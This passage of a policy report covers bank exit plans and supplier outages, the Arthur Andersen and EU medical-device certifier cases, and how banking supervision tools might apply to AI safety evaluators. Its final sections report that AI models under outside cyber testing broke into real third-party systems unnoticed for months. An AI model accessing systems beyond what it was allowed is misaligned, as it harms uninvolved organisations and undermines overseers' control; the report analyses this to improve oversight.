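The contract has to allow enough time to move. If Tarnside needs fourteen months to move and Brackwater can end the contract with three months' notice, Tarnside could go eleven months without a ledger. The ECB advises banks to match the supplier's notice period to the exit plan and to agree on a transition period during which the old service continues. If a contract covers several separate services, a bank should be able to end some of them and keep the rest where feasible.

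Finally, the plan should estimate the cost, assign tasks, and include rehearsals. The ECB recommends, at a minimum, that people who understand cloud technology review the plan in detail on paper, and that the staff who would perform the tasks be walked through them. It also considers it good practice to test the most critical steps periodically and to have someone other than the plan's author check that the plan is feasible. Tarnside could, for example, load last night's ledger into a competitor's system and see whether the balances match. It can hardly rehearse the whole exit, because that would mean moving its ledger.

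### When the supplier is already gone

An exit is orderly if the old supplier is still working and can help with the move, and stressed if the supplier has failed, perhaps overnight. If Brackwater went bankrupt, its engineers might leave within days, and Tarnside would have nobody to ask how the old database works.

The PRA's *Business continuity and exit plans*, a chapter of supervisory statement SS2/21, asks banks to plan for business continuity and for leaving a supplier, but concentrates on stressed exits. The PRA treats a stressed exit as a last resort for disruption that a bank can't manage in other ways. It accepts any method of exit, including moving to another supplier or taking the work in-house, as long as the bank's important services continue.

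The PRA also wants banks to consider temporary measures, such as software escrow, in which a neutral company holds a copy of the supplier's program and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. If Tarnside had the machines and skilled staff to run the old ledger, it could then keep using it while looking for a new one.

Cloud computing makes a sudden exit harder. The ECB warns that a cloud company technically can cut off any customer at any time, leaving neither the customer nor another provider able to resume the service. It recommends that banks prepare for this and make sure they can still get the data they need. A backup with the same cloud company may not be enough.

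The ECB separates exit plans from business continuity measures, such as backups and spare data centres. Continuity measures keep a service running in the short term, while an exit plan moves it elsewhere permanently. Tarnside needs a backup to make this afternoon's payments, and an exit plan in case Brackwater never resumes service.

### What the rules require

Under Article 28 of DORA (EU, 2022), a financial firm must be able to end a technology contract if the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract, or if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance. The firm must also be able to end the contract if there is evidence that the supplier manages its technology risks badly, or if the contract prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively.

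Firms must also have an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions. *Article 28.8*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires the strategy to cover the supplier's failure, worsening quality, and disruption from a badly delivered service. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to customers. It must document its plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. A more detailed EU regulation requires the plans to be realistic, with plausible scenarios and a timetable that fits the contract.

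SS2/21 sets out what British supervisors expect for each "material" outsourcing arrangement. A bank should start its exit plan before it signs the contract, while it can still compare suppliers and negotiate. It should define success in measurable terms, such as cost and time, and decide in advance who can activate the plan. The PRA also points out that testing the plan carries risks, including data theft. If Tarnside tests its ledger with a competing supplier, for example, it creates another copy of every customer's balance that could be stolen.

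The ECB's guide is more specific about sudden failures, though it creates no new legal duties. An abrupt end to a cloud service should not cause more downtime or data loss for critical functions than the bank has decided it can tolerate. The ECB also encourages banks to prepare for an extreme case in which all their relevant cloud services are unavailable, even if several companies provide them.

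### What supervisors have counted

European supervisors' published figures show how hard it would be to carry out many exit plans, but not what share of critical contracts have a tested one. In ESAs (2023), the three European Supervisory Authorities surveyed financial firms across Europe about their technology suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers large banks' outsourcing of all kinds, and the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) updates it.

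| Date of data | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | About 1,600 financial firms that supplied information voluntarily | About half use a critical service that they cannot replace |
| End of 2022 | 10,427 critical contracts between 109 large banks and outside suppliers | 5% impossible to move to another supplier; 20% impossible to bring in-house |
| End of 2022 | 29,022 critical contracts at the same banks, including those with companies in their own group | 12% do not comply with EU outsourcing guidelines |
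| End of 2023 | Large banks' spending on critical contracts with outside suppliers | 74% difficult and 9% impossible to move to another supplier |

The first survey may not represent the whole sector, and all the figures rely on the firms' own judgement. "Difficult" could mean that leaving a supplier would take six months or six years.

The contracts that banks can't move to another supplier tend to be large. At the end of 2022 they made up 5 per cent of critical outside contracts but 12.5 per cent of the spending, so on average they were about two and a half times as big as a typical critical contract. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that banks would also find it difficult or impossible to bring 95 per cent of their hard-to-replace services in-house. Taken together, the ECB's figures for the end of 2023 show that banks could easily switch supplier or bring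 the service in-house for only about 22 per cent of the spending. For about 3 per cent, the banks thought both options impossible.

An exit plan for that 3 per cent can be little more than a document. It may still be useful, since a bank that discovers it can't leave has a reason to keep better backups or choose differently next time. But the plan would not meet DORA's standard, which is that a bank can leave without disruption.

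The compliance figures don't show how many exit plans work either, because the guidelines cover much more than exits and the ECB could not tell from the registers why contracts fell short. Banks had not audited about 60 per cent of the non-compliant contracts in the previous three years, which suggests they were paying little attention to those contracts. A year later the non-compliant share had fallen to 9.9 per cent.

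DORA's registers should allow a better count because they record whether an exit plan exists and name the alternative supplier, though a plan that exists may not have been tested. The first registers confirmed that technology suppliers are hard to replace and their services hard to bring back in-house, according to ECB (2026). Management Solutions reports that the ECB also plans to look more closely at banks' reliance on the cloud and their readiness for disruption.

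### The update that disabled the machines it protected

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update went to Falcon, its program for detecting attackers, which runs deep inside the operating system partly so that attackers can't easily switch it off. When Falcon failed, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

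CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some computers could no longer run long enough to download the correction. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, and the keys were sometimes on a server that had also crashed.

The London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements that morning, although trading continued. Capitec, a South African bank, had problems with card payments, cash machines and its app, but restored these services the same day. Other repairs took longer, and six days after the update CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

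An exit plan did not help Tarnside, because cancelling its CrowdStrike contract would not have repaired the thousands of computers that had crashed. A spare data centre might not have helped either, because its machines would also have crashed if they had installed the same update. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

Backups from before the update helped. Microsoft advised its cloud customers to restore them if they had them. Computers without Falcon were unaffected, so a bank could protect itself by using a different security product in its spare data centre. It would then have to pay for and maintain two products, either of which might fail.

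Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, cites the outage as an example of a danger that traditional financial safety nets cannot absorb. Banks hold capital to survive losses on loans, but capital can't get crashed computers running again. CrowdStrike's own changes were more useful. It began releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a bad one should crash a few machines before it reaches the rest, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

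### A fault in Virginia and bank customers in Britain

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in a group of data centres in Virginia. Amazon traced it to an automated system that had left the internet address of one of its databases blank, so other programs could not find the database. Amazon fixed the address in under three hours, but other services had developed problems in the meantime, and full recovery took nearly fifteen hours.

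The outage hit Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same banking group, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Customers of various British banks could not access their accounts or pay online for several hours, according to Houthoff's *AFM and DNB publish report on digital dependence in the financial sector* (2025).

These customers were an ocean away from the fault. The PRA lists using data centres in different regions as one way to make cloud services resilient. This usually protects against a fire or a power cut, but it gives less protection if the other regions depend on something in Virginia, as some of Amazon's worldwide functions did. A bank may not know about such a dependency until it causes an outage.

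The banks have said little in public about whether backup arrangements shortened the disruption. A working copy of the service at another cloud company could have helped, if it didn't also rely on Amazon. But Tarnside would have to pay for that copy every day, keep its data up to date and train staff to use both systems. A cheaper version might let customers see their balances and make card payments but not apply for a mortgage, which is probably good enough for a one-day outage.

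Leaving Amazon would take months or years, so it would have made little sense as a response to an outage of hours. Both events tested continuity measures, but neither was a real test of exit plans. They showed that a second site is a weak safeguard if it shares software or a hidden dependency with the first. A large supplier's bankruptcy would be a much better test of an exit plan.

On the day of the outage, the Dutch central bank (DNB) and markets authority (AFM) published a report on the same kind of dependence. According to the law firm Houthoff, the regulators believe that exit plans and using several suppliers reduce the risk only partly, because switching is hard and Europe has too few equivalent alternatives. The regulators also worry that a foreign government could use European banks' reliance on its country's companies to apply pressure.

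### When everybody leaves at once

A plan that works for one bank may fail if every other customer tries the same thing, as clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen found when they all needed new auditors in 2002.

In an invented example, twelve banks use the same ledger supplier, and each has rehearsed a six-month move to a competitor called Hollin. Hollin has enough specialists to move three banks at a time. The supplier then announces that it will close in twelve months.

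| Months after the announcement | Banks moved if all twelve choose Hollin | Banks moved if six choose a second company with the same capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 (supplier closes) | 6 | 12 |
| 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 |

If all the banks choose Hollin, six lose their ledgers, three for six months and three for a year. Yet a supervisor who checked the twelve plans one at a time could reasonably have approved them all. If the supplier had gone bankrupt overnight, even the first three banks would have needed another way to keep their accounts for six months.

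Real banks may well choose the same alternatives, because few companies can run a large bank's systems. About half of what large euro-area banks spend on critical outside services goes to 30 suppliers. DORA might even reduce the choice. Some financial firms and suppliers told the Dutch regulators that small technology companies were unable or unwilling to meet its requirements and would stop serving the sector.

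Some contracts include "step-in rights", which let a customer take over the running of a service if the supplier fails, but these can run into the same problem. Twelve customers can't each take charge of the same staff and computers, though one perhaps could. When the PRA reviewed insurers' plans in 2019, it counted awareness of this difficulty as good practice.

The PRA also commended insurers that planned to act together if a shared supplier failed. They might jointly pay the supplier's staff to stay on and agree on who leaves first. Staggering the exits doesn't give Hollin any more specialists, but it can let banks with no fallback move before those that can manage for a year. It requires the old service to keep running, so it suits an orderly exit much better than a sudden one. Banks would also have to follow competition law when they coordinated, and each would have a reason to exaggerate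 how urgently it needed to move.

A bank that doesn't want to queue can pay for a backup contract, which reserves a place at another supplier. It should check whether the place is reserved for it alone, because Hollin could sell the same three places to all twelve banks and rely on no more than three needing one at the same time. To move all twelve within a year, Hollin would need twice as many specialists, and the banks would have to pay for people who might have little to do for decades.

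In the invented example, splitting the banks between two alternatives solves the problem without idle staff. No bank can arrange this alone, but supervisors could see from the DORA registers that all twelve are relying on Hollin, and warn them. This seems the cheapest improvement, but it works only where a second company exists. AFM and DNB's *Digital dependence of the financial sector* suggests that financial firms could help create one by adopting European alternatives together, giving a new supplier enough customers to survive.

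Making the original supplier more resilient can save all its customers from having to switch. For failures like CrowdStrike's and Amazon's, supplier resilience and the banks' own backups are more useful than any exit plan, which is a good argument for supervising the most important suppliers directly. Resilience helps less if a supplier runs out of money or decides to stop serving banks. Its customers then have to leave even if its computers work well, and they need another supplier with enough capacity to take them.

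## When an outside checker disappears or is in short supply

If a cloud company that keeps a bank's payments running fails, the payments stop. An auditor vouches for a company's accounts so that investors and lenders will trust them. If the auditor fails, the company can keep doing business until its next accounts are due, but investors no longer know how far to trust the last ones. A certifier vouches for a product in the same way, but its client may have less time if the certifier fails, because the client can't legally sell some products without a valid certificate.

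A company cannot keep a backup of its auditor's judgement the way a bank backs up its data, because a new auditor has to examine the accounts before signing them. A checker can also fail with all its equipment intact. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen still had its staff and working offices and computers when it collapsed in 2002.

### Andersen and Enron

Andersen audited Enron, an energy trading company, for sixteen years. Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, and Andersen approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had refused to sign. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

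As regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded documents and deleted emails about Enron. On 7 March 2002 a grand jury charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice. Andersen then audited about 2,400 American public companies and had worldwide revenue of over $9 billion, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the GAO, which investigates for the US Congress.

The charge was about the shredding, not the quality of Andersen's audits, and clients left before prosecutors had proved it. A conviction would bar the firm from auditing public companies, and any client that had stayed would then have to find a replacement quickly. By June, competitors had taken most of the major accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*. A jury convicted Andersen that month, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August.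 The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then Andersen had no audit business left.

### Where the clients went

GAO tracked 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002. Most went to one of the Big Four, the large firms that remained: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (now EY), KPMG and PwC.

| Client's assets | Companies tracked | Went to the Big Four | Went elsewhere |
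|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 85 (99%) | 1 |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 180 (97%) | 5 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 111 (96%) | 5 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 291 (92%) | 26 |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 271 (71%) | 110 |

These companies found new auditors quickly, partly because their old auditors were changing firms too. GAO also surveyed large companies, and of the 34 respondents that were former Andersen clients, half had followed their lead audit partner to a new firm. The Big Four could therefore take on Andersen's clients without training thousands of new people. A bank's replacement supplier could not count on hiring the old supplier's specialists if they were still busy keeping other customers' systems running.

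Mergers had already reduced eight large accounting firms to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. GAO measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Five equal firms would score 2,000 (5 × 20²) and four would score 2,500 (4 × 25²). American merger guidelines at the time treated any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

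Large companies had even less choice than those figures suggest. In GAO's survey, 94 per cent said they had at most three firms to switch to, and 88 per cent would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. Most of that 88 per cent doubted that smaller firms had the capacity, industry knowledge or reputation for the work. Yet 58 per cent thought they had enough choice, and 91 per cent would hire a firm that audited a competitor. Four firms would have been far too few if more companies had refused to share an auditor with a competitor.

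### Fees and quality after the collapse

Audit fees rose, but it is hard to attribute the rise to Andersen's disappearance. In GAO's survey, 93 per cent of companies said their fees had risen over the previous decade, and they were almost evenly divided on whether mergers and closures among the big firms had pushed fees up. About two thirds of the companies that had recently changed auditors said they paid the new one more. But companies that kept their auditor were also paying more than before, and after Enron, auditors had more work to do and more reason to fear lawsuits.

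GAO ran a simple model in which clients choose an auditor on price alone. It produced market shares close to the real ones, which suggests that a few firms could dominate even if they competed hard on price, though it doesn't prove that they did.

The evidence on quality is weaker still. GAO found no research linking changes in audit quality to the shrinking number of firms. About half of the surveyed companies that had changed auditors thought the new one was better, and fewer than a fifth thought it was worse. But company managers aren't ideal judges, since they may prefer an auditor who overlooks their mistakes.

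GAO returned to the subject in 2008 with a survey of almost 600 companies. It still saw no immediate threat to competition on fees, although about 60 per cent of large companies thought competition was insufficient, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008). According to CFO, GAO expected the concentration to last and noted that nobody had offered a great idea for creating more choice.

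### Four firms and the fear of three

Losing a second large audit firm would be harder to absorb than losing Andersen. Suppose KPMG audits a large bank, Deloitte designs its computer systems and PwC advises it on tax. Auditors may not check their own work, so if KPMG closed, only EY could take over at once, and it could charge more because it had no competitor. The bank could end its contract with Deloitte or PwC, but independence rules might still bar that firm from auditing any year in which it had done the other work. If the four firms were the same size, each of the other three would have to grow by a third to take on the failed firm's clients.

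Having only a few large audit firms gives the authorities a reason to be lenient with them. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters to wealthy Americans. Prosecutors charged several of its former partners but agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers concluded that the government was afraid of reducing the four large firms to three. If a large firm's partners believe that too, they have less to fear from a bad audit, though they still risk fines, lawsuits and prison.

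Competition was unlikely to solve the problem on its own. GAO thought smaller firms lacked the staff, capital, expertise, international reach and reputation to join the Big Four, and warned that the number of large firms could fall again.

### Britain's abandoned reforms

Britain took up the question after Carillion, a construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had audited it for nineteen years. Four big reviews followed, including one by the competition authority. The reformers wanted to help the audit market survive the loss of a large firm, bring smaller firms into large audits, and separate auditing from consulting.

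To improve resilience, the government proposed in 2021 that the regulator monitor the audit firms' health and be able to make a weak firm deal with its problems. This might give clients and officials some warning of a slow financial decline, but it would be less useful in a case like Andersen's, where a profitable firm lost its clients' trust in weeks.

The competition authority wanted most of the 350 largest listed companies to have two auditors, who would both sign the accounts. The government preferred a "managed shared audit", in which a small firm works alongside a larger one, as Board Agenda explains. For example, a company with twenty subsidiaries could have a smaller firm audit four of them while a Big Four firm remained responsible for the group's accounts. The smaller firm would gain experience and might be ready to take over more work in an emergency. But the company would have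 to pay two teams to coordinate, and either team might assume that the other had checked something.

The third reform went furthest because it did not need a new law. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, asked the Big Four to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their businesses by mid-2024, and the firms agreed. Each audit practice would have its own oversight board, and its partners' pay would depend mainly on audit profits. This should give consulting clients less influence over audit partners' pay, but auditors and consultants still share a name, and a scandal in one business can damage the other. EY considered splitting the two businesses completely worldwide but gave up in 2023 after its American leaders objected.

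The bill, which never reached Parliament, would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator and applied the strictest audit rules to more companies, according to XBRL International's *UK drops audit reform legislation* (2026). On 19 January 2026 the responsible minister wrote to a parliamentary committee to say that the government would not go ahead. The letter gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise companies' costs, audits had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time (McDougall, 2026). The government still intends to give the FRC a proper legal basis at some point. Pensions Expert reported that investors called the decision "disappointing". The Institute of Directors complains in *The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill* that the government buried the news in the thirteenth paragraph of a press release.

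The minister was right that audits had improved, and the regulator agrees in FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). Better audits make mistakes rarer, but they don't give clients another auditor to turn to if a large firm collapses. The Big Four earned 98 per cent of the 350 companies' audit fees in 2024, which works out at about 2,400 on the concentration index. All 29 companies that changed auditors that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

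Smaller firms have made some progress without a law, raising their share of these audits from 6 per cent in 2020 to 13 per cent in 2024. But they earned only 2 per cent of the fees, so they were mostly auditing the smaller companies on the list. The FRC also still finds a gap in quality between the largest firms and the rest, so a company that insists on the Big Four may have a good reason, but its choice denies smaller firms the practice they need to improve.

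### The breast implants and the certifier

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a pacemaker or breast implant until a "notified body" has checked it. Notified bodies are independent organisations, mostly private companies, that national authorities designate to certify medium- and high-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the production system of the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

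PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, so the case alone does not show that the certifier was lax by the standards of the time. French courts disagreed about whether it had been negligent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the old rules did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. But PIP's invoices could have provided that evidence by showing which silicone it was buying.

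The scandal was one of several, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes had also harmed patients, and manufacturers had collected too little clinical evidence about some devices. National authorities supervised notified bodies very differently, and notified bodies admitted that some of them examined devices more thoroughly than others. A certificate from any notified body allowed a device to be sold throughout the European market, so a manufacturer could look for an undemanding body. Strict supervision in France could not protect French patients from devices certified by a lax body elsewhere.

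### Eighteen certifiers for a continent

The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 that required notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and examine clinical evidence more closely. Every existing body also had to reapply for designation, prove that it had enough qualified staff, and let teams of national and Commission experts inspect its offices.

About 80 notified bodies worked under the old rules at the start of the 2010s. At the end of 2020, a few months before the new rules took effect, only 18 had been designated under them, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. Some of the others had left the business, and many were still waiting for designation.

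The EU's deadline for manufacturers depended on a slow procedure for designating certifiers, which has taken 1,041 days on average. A certifier that applied in November 2017, as soon as it could, and waited that long would have been designated in October 2020. The rules were originally due to apply in May 2020, though the pandemic delayed them to May 2021. Two of the longest steps were the review of the applicant's plan to correct its faults and the national authority's final decision, both of which came after the inspection.

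Device makers also had less choice than the number of notified bodies suggested, because each body may certify only certain types of device and few cover the most complex ones, such as powered implants. A body that wants to add a type must go through the whole procedure again, and by late 2025 only three of nine such requests had succeeded.

### Moving the deadline

Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale, and most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Survey data in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) show that this deadline was unrealistic.

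| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

(The last fall in applications comes from a change in how some bodies count them.)

In the six months to October 2022, notified bodies issued about 150 certificates a month. At that rate they would have issued fewer than 5,000 by May 2024, compared with about 25,000 under the old rules. Manufacturers might have dropped some of the old devices anyway, but hospitals would probably still have lost many that worked well.

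In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they met conditions such as applying for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024. A year after the first extension, the EU also gave makers of laboratory tests until 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the test's risk.

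The extension reduced the risk of shortages, but it also put patients at risk, because a device with weak clinical evidence could now stay on sale for up to four and a half more years under the rules under which it was first approved. It also rewarded manufacturers who had waited, since those who had paid early for a new certificate had to compete with them.

### The queue in 2026

By February 2026 the EU had 52 notified bodies for medical devices, almost three times as many as at the end of 2020. The European Commission considers capacity for ordinary devices to be roughly back to its old level. But much of the work still goes to a few bodies. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

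Waiting times are a better guide to the backlog than the nearly 15,000 applications without a matching certificate, not all of which are still waiting. That total includes 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, as well as applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. About half of the notified bodies usually take 13 to 18 months to approve both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, and another two fifths take longer. These times exclude the wait for a contract, which is under two months in most cases.

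Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. The bodies seldom cited lack of staff as a reason for refusing an application.

RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies added 5,161 medical device certificates in 2025, only 7 per cent fewer than the 5,565 added in 2024. The total grew by 45 per cent, after almost doubling the year before, but the rate fell mainly because the starting total was larger, which does not suggest a new bottleneck. RAPS also cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. In another survey, 61 per cent of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages. Supply chain problems and low profits also cause shortages, and the Commission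 could not work out how many were due to the rules.

### Supervising checkers without losing them

Before Enron, American auditors largely supervised themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt. In June 2001, Andersen had already paid a $7 million penalty, an amount it earned in about seven hours, over its audits of the company Waste Management. Like the old rules for notified bodies, this system allowed poor checking to continue.

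The authorities then overcorrected. The indictment destroyed Andersen, including the many offices that had never worked for Enron. The EU made all its notified bodies qualify again at once, though it had accused none of them of a crime, and this left too few for several years.

Much of the damage came from how the authorities applied strict supervision. Regulators can punish a firm without closing it, using penalties heavier than a trivial fine but short of a criminal charge. Congress created a public regulator in 2002 that regularly inspects auditors and can discipline them, and in 2023 Britain's FRC fined KPMG £21 million over Carillion without driving away its other clients. The EU could have waited until, say, 40 certifiers were designated before starting the manufacturers' deadline. Lawmakers would then have had to accept the old certificates for longer, which they eventually did anyway.

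It is less clear that the stricter European rules have made patients safer. No major device scandal has occurred since they took effect, but many devices are still on sale under old certificates, and another scandal like PIP could take years to come to light. The demanding entry tests reduced the number of notified bodies but did not make those that passed equally thorough. The European Commission found that they still interpret the rules differently and that national supervision remains uneven.

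In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision that, according to a UK government memorandum, would generally stop certificates from expiring after five years. This could free a lot of capacity. If 15,000 certificates each needed renewal every five years, notified bodies would have to process 3,000 renewals a year on top of new applications. But renewal also forces them to re-examine devices that have been on sale for years, so without it patients would depend more on other checks.

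National governments mostly welcome the plan to supervise notified bodies more closely, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The proposal would also cut fees for small manufacturers, which several governments fear could endanger the finances of notified bodies, especially smaller ones. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

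## Which banking tools fit AI evaluators

The argument for supervising AI evaluators as governments supervise banks' shared suppliers has five premises:

1. Competing developers rely on the same few evaluators.
2. Those evaluators are hard to replace.
3. An evaluator's failure can harm people other than its clients.
4. Supervision would reduce that harm at a bearable cost.
5. Some authority could do the supervising.

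The premise about reliance is the best supported. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most capable models. They worked at a handful of nonprofits and government-backed institutes, all in the United States and Britain. Developers run about two thirds of the evaluations in their system cards themselves, so a developer that lost every outside evaluator would still have most of its results, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's own reporting.

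How hard an evaluator is to replace depends on the job. A bank's ledger runs continuously, but each new model is a separate assignment, so a developer can give the next one to another evaluator without moving any data. Irregular's attack exercises, for example, take two or three days. An embedded evaluator is harder to replace, because a team that has spent eleven weeks learning how a company works takes that knowledge with it when it leaves. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its staff took many clients with them to the remaining audit firms, but staff at a failed evaluator might move to a developer instead.

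The premise about harm to others looks weak for an outage. When an evaluator stops work, the developer can usually release its model anyway, sometimes even under the EU's Code of Practice. After the Irregular break-ins, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and its customers could keep using Claude throughout.

Other failures do hurt outsiders. The companies that Irregular's test models broke into had never hired Irregular, and a wrong favourable report could harm far more people. So the premise that failures harm outsiders holds for spreading faults and shared blind spots, but hardly for unavailability. This limits which banking tools fit, because much of banking regulation aims to keep services running, and interruptions are the least urgent problem with evaluators.

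British regulators expected designation to cost a provider about £500,000 a year. That would be negligible for Accenture, but if an evaluator's average employee costs £150,000 (an invented figure), it would be about 7 per cent of payroll at a firm of 50 people, like Irregular, and a third at a firm of ten. The European and British regimes are also too new to show that oversight prevents failures. Some of their tools cost very little, though, so this premise is better judged tool by tool.

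Finding an authority to supervise evaluators is the hardest part. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have the technical staff, but they test models themselves, so they would be supervising their own partners and competitors. The British institute also had an incident in July 2026. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers, but METR gives it technical help, and the main evaluators are outside the EU. Bank supervisors know how to inspect a supplier but not how to judge a test for deception. A government could fairly quickly set up an office that only kept records and received incident reports, since it would need much less expertise than one that judged evaluators' work.

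### Weak suppliers and unlicensed clients

Banks wanted help with their suppliers partly because cloud companies could dictate terms to them. In AI, the developers have more power than the evaluators who supply them. For example, OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who may work on its pilot, and Anthropic dropped part of METR's review partway through.

A regime copied from banking would therefore put new duties on evaluators, the weaker party, and give developers more ways to pressure them. It would also need rules that protect evaluators. In Britain, companies that run simulated cyberattacks on banks must tell regulators if a bank pressures them. AI evaluators could have the same duty, and developers could be required to report whenever they end an evaluation early or narrow its scope.

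European supervisors' last resort against a cloud company is to order banks to stop using it, and the banks obey because they need their licences. AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model. An authority that found an evaluator careless could publish a warning, but it couldn't make OpenAI or Google stop using that evaluator unless legislators gave it that power.

For now, the developers do some of the enforcing. Anthropic can insist on its rules for outside cyber testers because it can withhold the model. But this makes the evaluator answerable to the company it is supposed to check, and a developer that disliked a report could later fault the evaluator's security as a pretext. A neutral inspector who reported to all the evaluator's clients would remove most of the temptation to do this.

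There is also no rule about who is responsible for a failure. A bank remains responsible for what its suppliers do. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, while Meta blamed its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). When Martin asked Irregular and three of its clients whether any victims were considering legal action, none responded. Making a developer liable for what its models do during an outside test would give it a strong reason to ask whether the internet connection was off.

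### A short register

The register of contracts is the easiest banking tool to copy. DORA's registers cover thousands of financial firms, but if seven AI developers each had a dozen evaluation contracts, their register would have only 84 entries.

Each entry could name the evaluator, the kind of test, and whether the evaluator gets a model with weaker safeguards. It should also list what evaluators share, such as funders and scoring software.

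When Irregular would not say in early August 2026 whether it had other affected clients, an official with a register could have seen Google listed with the other three and called the company the same day.

The register should be confidential and leave out dates and model names, because developers could object that a contract may reveal an unreleased model and that a list of everyone who holds models without their usual filters would help thieves. These concerns aren't good reasons to have no register, especially since system cards already name many of the evaluators.

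### The Irregular incidents under the American notification rule

Under the American rule, a supplier warns its client banks of incidents that disrupt its services for four hours or more, and a bank has 36 hours to report a serious incident to its regulator.

Applied literally, the rule would have done little in the Irregular case. The break-ins harmed real computer systems, which makes them computer-security incidents, but they did not interrupt Irregular's service because the tests ran as usual. Irregular's duty to warn its clients might have begun only when it paused the affected evaluations, because the pause disrupted the service.

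A sensible version for AI would replace the four-hour disruption with any unauthorised access to an outside system. The table applies that version to the events and shows the latest possible deadlines, assuming that each developer recognised its own incident on the day it learned of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the adapted rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| January to 22 July | Models break into real systems and nobody notices | Nothing |
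| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic tells the authority by noon on 26 July |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular | Irregular warns every affected client as soon as possible |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | OpenAI tells the authority by noon on 31 July |
| By 31 July | Irregular has told the other affected developers | Meta and Google tell the authority by noon on 2 August |
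| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | Nothing further |

The date for Meta and Google is based on Irregular's statement, reported by Constantin, that it told the relevant developers in late July. If that is right, the authority would have known about all four developers roughly 47 days before the public did. It could have warned other evaluators with similar networks and asked every developer to search its old transcripts while the evidence was fresh.

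The rule would not have sped up Irregular's own warning much. Two days is a reasonable time to work out which clients a fault has affected. The rule also only requires suppliers to warn clients. Anthropic, the client in this case, found the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday. An AI version should require clients to warn suppliers as well.

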